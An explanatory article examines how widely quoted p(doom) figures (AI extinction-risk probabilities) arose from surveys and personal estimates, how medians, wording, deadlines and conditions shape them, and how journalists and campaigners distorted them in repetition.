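# How widely quoted p(doom) figures spread and whether they shape later estimates

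## What p(doom) figures are and why their agreement is disputed

p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Researchers, executives and journalists have published dozens of these figures, mostly since 2023, as a percentage or a range of percentages. A few turn up again and again: medians of 5% and 10% from surveys of AI researchers, the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six (for existential catastrophe from every cause), and the 10–20% that several famous scientists and executives have given. Such a number becomes a headline figure when people quote it widely without the question, conditions or range that produced it.

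All of these figures are subjective probabilities. They express how strongly someone believes something, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI hazards, finds no standard method for estimating them. People judge for themselves how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it do what its makers intend, and how well governments will cope, then turn those judgments into a number. In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, put the risk at 10–20%. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) presents this figure alongside Hinton's remark to CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

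### From forum shorthand to newspaper term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Tyler gave no estimate, but asked why people had so consistently set p(doom) too high. One reason Tyler suggested was attention-seeking, citing the notice the astronomer Martin Rees had received for writing of a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*. Tyler meant the end of the world in general. The narrower sense, doom by AI, developed later among forum members and AI researchers who wanted a quick way to compare their worries.

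The press picked the term up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in neural networks, began to warn of the dangers in public. In July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term as tech slang and adding that a high number makes you a "doomer", so the figure had become a label for people as well as a forecast. This annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky recalls telling people for two decades to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to invent p(doom) and trade that.

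A second wave came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, posted a p(doom) figure of more than 10% within a decade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

### What the numbers refer to

Two people who both say 10% may be answering different questions, partly because they may define "doom" differently. Public lists give a figure of 50% for Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he put the chance of extinction at about 20%. The larger number covers existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *Taboo P(doom)* objects to using a single word for both everyone dying and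 humanity losing most of its future, because these are different outcomes and preventing them may take different measures. The campaign group PauseAI, which publishes the *List of p(doom) values*, uses a looser definition that counts social collapse after a large cyberattack as a possible "doom", though survivors might recover from it.

Time horizons vary as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. In the same week, the software engineer known as 15 gave less than 1% for human extinction by 2100. PauseAI warns that many speakers leave out the time horizon, which greatly affects the yearly risk a figure implies. If the danger is the same every year, a total risk *p* over *T* years implies a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). A 10% risk is therefore about 1.05% a year over ten years, but about 0.105% a year over a century. The yearly risk can't be calculated for one of the survey medians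 because, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out, the question gave no date.

P(doom) figures also depend on the conditions attached to them. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a 50% estimate in October 2026 for what happens if somebody builds artificial superintelligence. A reader who accepted Irving's number and thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of being built would put the risk from it at 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Conditions can also change one person's figure a lot. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last edited in December 2023, lists the researcher Rohin Shah's 2020 estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI and his estimate a year later of 33–70% for extinction if literally nobody tries to address the problem. The two estimates are compatible, but a reader who saw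 only the numbers might think Shah had become much more worried.

Harford describes a stricter approach, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses defined in advance, ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These estimates are far lower than Hubinger's, but both the forecasters and the question are different, so the gap cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

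### Medians and means

A survey's summary figure also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would still be 5%.

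Real answers about AI are skewed in the same way, with many low figures and a tail of very high ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which one version of the question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The median is the middle of the range of respondents, while the mean is pulled up by the very high answers. "Researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 14%" can therefore both be accurate reports of the same answers, but neither shows how far apart the respondents were.

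### Three ways to arrive at 10%

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it by more than its value as evidence warrants. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes the classic demonstration. Experimenters asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among participants who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the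 whole 20-point difference was anchoring.

A published p(doom) is a harder case, because the person who published it may know something. Three people might all say 10% for different reasons. Ruth worked the figure out from technical reports and a chain of argument. Karl thinks Ruth is a careful judge and chose to adopt Ruth's answer. Mei saw "10%" in a headline a minute before being asked for an estimate, and would otherwise have said 3%. Karl is showing deference, which means deliberately moving one's estimate towards another person's because their opinion is evidence. Mei's estimate is at least partly the result of anchoring. If the headline was good enough evidence to justify a move from 3% to 5%, the other five percentage points are anchoring, though Mei may sincerely believe that the whole estimate came from reflection.

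Omar has never heard of Ruth, but he has read the same reports and also arrives at 10%. He and Ruth agree because they share evidence. If Ruth finds a mistake in the arithmetic and drops to 2%, Karl will lower his estimate too when he hears of it. Omar has no reason to change his unless the mistake was in the reports. Mei, who doesn't know where the headline got its number, will probably keep saying 10%.

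People do meet these numbers as Mei did. The software engineer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes seeing a viral post with a figure above 10%, looking the term up, and finding that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stood at 10–25%. Work like Ruth's is rarer in public but it exists. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk by 2070 into six steps, each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. AI Impacts sets them out:

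| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
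| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these six probabilities gives about 5%, but each of them is a judgement, so people can use the same model and still disagree. Nate Soares, another researcher, got 77% from it, and Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

### Impressions and all-things-considered estimates

Forecasters and philosophers have terms for the difference between Ruth's kind of number and Karl's. An independent impression, as EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines it, is a belief formed without deference to other people's beliefs. It may draw on the reasons other people give, but not on the mere fact that they hold the opinion. An all-things-considered estimate also takes that fact into account. The EA Forum entry notes that the writer Gregory Lewis made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things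 considered".

A person's independent impression can differ widely from the estimate they give after allowing for other people's opinions. Hinton has given an independent impression above 50% alongside the better-known 10–20%, which allows for the opinions of others. Other people's opinions also influenced the mathematician Timothy Gowers before any number changed. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that climate change had until recently been the greater worry, but that many very intelligent people disagreed, and that Gowers had thought much less about extinction by AI than about climate change. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety and resolved to think the matter through.

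This kind of deference is often sensible, but it makes a group look more united than its members' reasoning is. Suppose three people have independent impressions of 2%, 10% and 48%, which average 20%. If each learns the average and, out of modesty, moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 11%, 15% and 34%. The range has narrowed from 46 points to 23, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A newcomer who mistakes the revised figures for independent impressions, and reads the narrower range as growing agreement among experts, counts the same opinions twice. *EA Concepts* therefore advises people to share their initial impressions in a discussion even when they no longer fully believe them, so that the group gets what each person privately knows. Published p(doom) figures are seldom labelled as either independent impressions or revised estimates.

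### Whether agreement counts as corroboration

Many published p(doom) figures fall between 5% and 20%. Their agreement is corroboration only if the judgements behind them are at least partly independent. If ten people took 10% from the same calculation, their answers count as one estimate, and any mistake in the calculation affects all ten. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people feel most confident when their sources of information agree, and that sources often agree because they overlap. Yet for sources of a given quality, overlapping ones allow less accurate predictions than independent ones.

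One explanation for the cluster is that a few early numbers became famous, and later estimators anchored on them or repeated them. Critics of p(doom) tend to assume something like this. Wright (2026) titled a piece *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, and Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim around it. If so, readers will give such a figure more weight than it deserves. But neither objection shows that estimators copied earlier figures, because a number can be poorly founded without being copied.

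The rival explanation is that people share evidence and reasonably defer to one another. People who follow AI read much the same research and watch the same systems improve, so similar conclusions would be unsurprising even if they never discussed them. When they do, moving towards the views of well-informed colleagues may improve their estimates. The clustered estimates would then be informative, though less so than the same number of independent ones.

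There may also be little agreement to explain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which draws its estimates from PauseAI's list, reports expert guesses from 0% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Given that range, the 5% to 20% band could be prominent because of which figures people choose to quote. The figures in that band also differ in whether they cover extinction or lesser disasters, and in whether they cover decades or centuries. Estimates of different things can match without any common cause.

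## Where the most quoted figures came from

The 5% and 10% figures that journalists attribute to AI researchers come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016, asking almost the same questions each time. The one-in-six figure is philosopher Toby Ord's own estimate of the combined risk from all threats to humanity's future, with AI contributing the most. Several estimates published before the surveys and Ord's figure now appear mostly in lists.

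### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2022, they contacted about 4,271 authors from the same conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. In 2023, the team widened the list to six publication venues and offered participants $50 each. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

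All three surveys asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five kinds of overall impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

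That 5% is conditional on HLMI being built, so a respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build it could still answer 5%, or 50%. The question also has no deadline, and its "e.g." leaves open which outcomes besides extinction are bad enough to count. The wording may also affect the answers. AI Impacts notes that Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers a similar but not identical question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

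The median stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, but respondents disagreed widely and other figures fell. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The 5% is also one of five medians that don't form a consistent forecast. Each respondent's five answers add up to 100%, and so do the five means from 2022 (24, 26, 18, 17 and 14), apart from rounding. The five medians (10, 20, 15, 10 and 5) add up to only 60%, so they can't be read together as the typical researcher's view of the future.

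### The three extinction questions

Since "extremely bad" is vague, the team added two direct questions about extinction in 2022 and another in 2023. Each respondent saw only one of them, chosen at random. The plain wording asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and ..." of the species. Another version blames "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" for the same outcome. The version new in 2023 repeats the plain wording and adds a deadline of 100 years. The results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

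| Wording | Year | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no deadline | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | 149 |
| Plain, no deadline | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | 162 |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Plain, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The researchers' 10% is therefore the median answer to one wording of the question, which 162 people saw in 2022 and 661 in 2023. The team itself helped link that figure to the 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* labels the result "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", which reads like a range of opinion but is a pair of medians from different questions.

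It is strange that the control wording got the higher answer, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people answered each question, or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a scenario by how well it fits one's picture of the event. A story about losing control is easier to picture than "AI advances". Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 data. Going by the published standard deviations, the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the control wording had the higher median in both years. But the medians exaggerate the gap. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to land on 5% or 10%, and a modest shift of opinion can double it.

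In 2023 the HLMI question had a mean answer of 9%, against 16.2% for the plain wording. This is also surprising, because the HLMI question assumes that the most dangerous technology exists and counts every extremely bad outcome. The format may be responsible, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, which a single question about extinction doesn't require.

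None of these questions covers extinction alone. The team included "disempowerment" because it cared about outcomes that would amount to the end of humanity even if some people survived. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace counts the lack of a question on extinction alone among the survey's real limitations. Some respondents wrote in about harms other than extinction, and Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they gave.

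### Why the means are so much higher than the medians

When the median probability in a survey is 5%, the lower half of the answers must lie between 0% and 5%, while the upper half can lie anywhere from 5% to 100%. Surveys about dates are lopsided in the same way. In a poll from 2012 and 2013, reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents named the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance. They could not choose a year in the past but could choose one as late as 5000. In one group, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2073.

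On the plain wording of the extinction question in 2023, half of the respondents answered 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%. The lower half contributed at most 2.5 points to that mean, so the upper half must have contributed at least 13.7 points and averaged at least 27%. It is therefore possible that few respondents held a view close to the mean.

Part of this division may come from how much people have read and thought about the subject. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts with strong machine learning skills had limited exposure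 to the basic concepts of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps that Field identified. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and gives low estimates, while the other sees it as an agent that they can't control and gives high ones.

### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several of these critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. He added that when people are asked to assume HLMI, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. His criticism of the HLMI question is fair, but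 the three extinction questions don't assume HLMI.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She guessed that such a survey attracts people who are eager to be heard and junior people, who get less email. She also pointed out that the six venues included no conference devoted to AI ethics. Others were suspicious of the survey's funding because some of it came from organisations that support effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

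Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Grace adds that much of the funding went to paying respondents. The payments were meant to bring in people with no special interest in the survey, so they would be an odd way to bias it.

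The team also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with 1,000 or more citations replied at 69% of the average rate, which partly supports Mitchell's guess. People in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, though industry and academia had the same median of 5%. The answers from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are more telling, because these people are unlikely to have responded to raise the alarm. Their median was also 5%.

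These checks make it hard to believe that a committed minority produced the 5%, but they don't establish that the figure holds for the whole field. On the HLMI question, 42% of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%. If 52% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%, though it would take a much larger difference to bring it close to zero. A ten-point difference could easily go unnoticed, because almost nothing is known about what non-respondents think. The 2024 survey included a link for people to explain why they had declined, but only about a dozen out of tens of thousands used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help the case for slowing AI down.

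### Surveys and panels since 2023

In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". The 2023 medians are still the ones people quote, although respondents gave them before reasoning models and agents that work alone for hours arrived.

A larger survey, run by a team at University College London in the summer of 2024, questioned more than 4,200 AI researchers but did not ask for a probability. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are about equal, and 9% that the risks are greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers suggested extinction was not the main worry. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can think that AI has a one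 in twenty chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation first, or judge the benefits to be greater overall. Non-response is a bigger problem here than in Grace's surveys, since only 4% of those invited took part.

Researchers may have become more pessimistic since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But this is a view about policy, so it can't be converted into a p(doom).

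The most recent probabilities come from a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

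| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The familiar 5% and 10% appear again in the bottom row, but there they are estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, dies. That would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could recover, so the chance of extinction should be lower. The medians also depend on the scenario. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and a forecaster thought them equally likely, the experts' figures for 2100 would combine to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%.

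*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or nearly extinct by 2100 from any cause. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

In the same month, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard using an adapted version of the plain wording. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the researchers' 5%. The talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it presumably drew people who were already worried. The organisers also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges to choose from instead of a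 blank space. The result is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers now think.

### Ord's one in six

Ord was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. The book puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) at one in ten. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe, but a disaster that killed most people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

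The total combines separate guesses about separate dangers. After AI, the largest are engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human making, at one in 30 each, and a group of other human-made risks at one in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get one in 1,000 each, and all natural hazards together about one in 10,000. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the chance of escaping each one, multiplied together:

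0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82

That leaves a risk of about 18%, close to Ord's one in six (16.7%). Ord warned that the entries would not add up exactly, partly to avoid a false impression of precision. AI accounts for more of the total than all the other risks combined, so the reliability of the one-in-six figure depends largely on his one-in-ten estimate for AI.

Ord explained the one in ten figure in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He multiplied a roughly 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 50% follows the opinion of AI experts that he reports in the book. The 20% is his own judgement, which he formed without a calculation after considering how hard it might be to give such systems the right goals.

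Ord also discusses the 2016 survey in *The Precipice* and finds it remarkable that the typical leading researcher saw a one in twenty chance of an extremely bad outcome from the field's ultimate goal. His own estimate is twice that, so he didn't simply copy the survey's figure, but his estimate isn't independent evidence either, because he knew the survey's result.

Ord wrote that each of the book's estimates was meant to have the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, which includes most of the p(doom) figures famous people have given since. The estimates also account for the efforts Ord expected people to make as the dangers grew. Ord compared the century to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity would probably remove before pulling the trigger. Without those efforts, the total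 risk would be nearer one in three.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the main dangers and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Ord saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's estimates in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, mainly because he thinks the book's arguments don't support numbers this large. On climate change, for example, Ord examines how warming might destroy humanity's future, finds no convincing way it could, and still assigns a risk of one in 1,000. Ord can answer that a small probability reasonably allows for what scientists don't yet know. That defence works better for one in 1,000 than for one in ten, where the size of the number matters more and the book offers no step-by-step derivation.

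Thorstad raises a further objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), accepting the high estimate and working out what follows from it. If the risk is *r* in every century, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − *r*)/*r*. At one in six, that is (5/6)/(1/6), or five. A future of about five more centuries is far too short to give the reduction of this century's risk the astronomical value that people often claim for it, unless the risk drops steeply later on. Ord expects such a drop, since *The Precipice* treats the present as a dangerous period that will last a few centuries at most, but Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to believe it. The dispute doesn't challenge the one in six itself, but it shows that the number can't support the conclusion people most often draw from it without a second forecast, about the centuries after this one.

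### Estimates from before 2020

Other academics had estimated the risk of global catastrophe before Ord. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in a 2002 paper on existential risks that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no deadline. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than a 50% chance of surviving to 2100. Rees's 50% and Leslie's 30% would be compatible even if they had the same deadline, because civilisation could collapse without humanity dying out.

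All three covered every kind of danger, and none gave a separate figure for AI. A separate figure appeared in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave a questionnaire to participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were 19% for human extinction from any cause before 2100 and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. Molecular nanotechnology weapons, a prominent fear at the time, also got 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and some blank answers may have meant zero.

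A median of 5% for AI was published eight years before Grace's first survey found the same number among machine learning researchers. The groups and the questions were very different. The conference question had a deadline of 2100 and covered only extinction, while the survey question had no deadline and asked people to assume HLMI.

| Source | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
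| Leslie, 1996 | 30% | Human extinction, any cause | Five centuries | None | Personal judgement |
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Existential disaster, any cause | None | None | Personal judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50% | End of present civilisation, any cause | 2100 | None | Personal judgement |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% | Human extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Median of informal survey |
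| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | Human extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | None | Median of informal survey |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 5% | "Extremely bad" long-run impact | None | HLMI exists | Median of researchers |
| Ord, 2020 | One in six | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 100 years | Allows for likely efforts to reduce risk | Personal judgement, combining separate risks |
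| Ord, 2020 | One in ten | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | Allows for likely efforts to reduce risk | Personal judgement, 50% × 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | Median of researchers |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | The same, from inability to control AI | None | None | Median of researchers |
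| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | None | Median of researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2% | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Median of expert panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 10% | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median of expert panel |

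## How the figures change as they are repeated

A p(doom) figure usually starts as the probability of a particular event, often with a deadline or a condition. People who repeat it tend to keep the number but drop or alter the rest, and sometimes they change the number too. Campaigners, journalists, economists and sceptics have all made such changes, many of which are easy to trace because the original survey, post or interview is still online.

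### Half of 162 people become half of AI researchers

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think it has a 10% chance of crashing. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology. They wrote that half of the over 700 academics and researchers questioned in a 2022 survey thought it at least 10% likely that future AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently powerless.

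AI Impacts ran the survey in 2022, and 738 people did respond to it. But it asked about extinction in two ways and put each wording to only some of them. The essay combined the size of the whole survey with the result of one question and a description that better fits the other. Its "half" comes from the question about human inability to control AI. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, counts 162 answers to that question, 81 of them at 10% or more. The other question, which asked more plainly about "future AI advances", had 149 answers with a median of 5%, so fewer than half of them can have been 10% or more.

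The claim then spread beyond the essay. Harris repeated it in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk released on YouTube that April, and again on a podcast and on television, as Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* recounts. Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, repeated the essay's sentence along with the plane analogy. The physicist Max Tegmark used a shorter version in Time magazine. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* covered the talk but left the 10% figure out of its headline.

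| Version | Who holds the view | The view |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Half of the 162 people who answered | At least a 10% chance that inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | At least a 10% chance of extinction from inability to control AI |
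| Tegmark in Time | Half of AI researchers | At least a 10% chance that AI causes extinction |
| BroBible headline | Half of AI researchers | AI could cause extinction |

The last version, that AI could cause extinction, sounds the most alarming but is the weakest claim, because even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would agree with it.

NBC's report was closer to the data. In a transcript posted as *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fits the survey's HLMI question, on which AI Impacts reports that 48% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. By Sundin's count, 559 people answered that question, more than three times as many as the New York Times version was based on. Holt left out the assumption that HLMI will exist, but his sentence was otherwise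 right.

Critics of the claim also made a mistake. Sundin calculates a 4% response rate for the loss-of-control question by dividing its 162 answers by the 4,271 researchers contacted. Most of those who didn't answer never saw the question. AI Impacts assigns the wordings at random, and in the 2023 survey an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random group of 162 is small but usable. If half of them say 10% or more, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about four percentage points, so the share among all 738 respondents was probably between 42% and 58%.

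The more serious problems are that only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and that Harris and the others chose the question with the higher answer. That choice mattered even more in the 2023 survey, where 51% gave a probability of at least 10% on the loss-of-control wording, but only 38% did so on the HLMI question. "Half of AI researchers" was then roughly right for the first question but much too high for the second.

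### A median becomes everyone's opinion

The 5% from the 2023 survey changed in a different way. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, as Scientific American correctly reported. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* instead reported that a majority, nearly 58%, thought there was a 5% chance. That figure matches the share who gave "extremely bad" at least 5% on the HLMI question. Since 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, most of Semafor's majority put the risk at 10% or higher.

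Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and described the 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Only the wording about control had a median of 10%, so the reported figure is half the median answer to the question the article describes. After the previous survey, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had warned against a different misreading, that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome and the rest don't.

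### "Within the next decade" becomes "by 2030"

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The two posts used "decade" for different periods, since Coxon's ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036.

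Most of the early coverage kept Hubinger's figure intact. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the event, the deadline and the qualifier "over". So did the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The BBC also reported Hubinger's view that the risk from current models was low, which readers needed in order to understand that he was worried about systems that don't exist yet. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also included the deadline.

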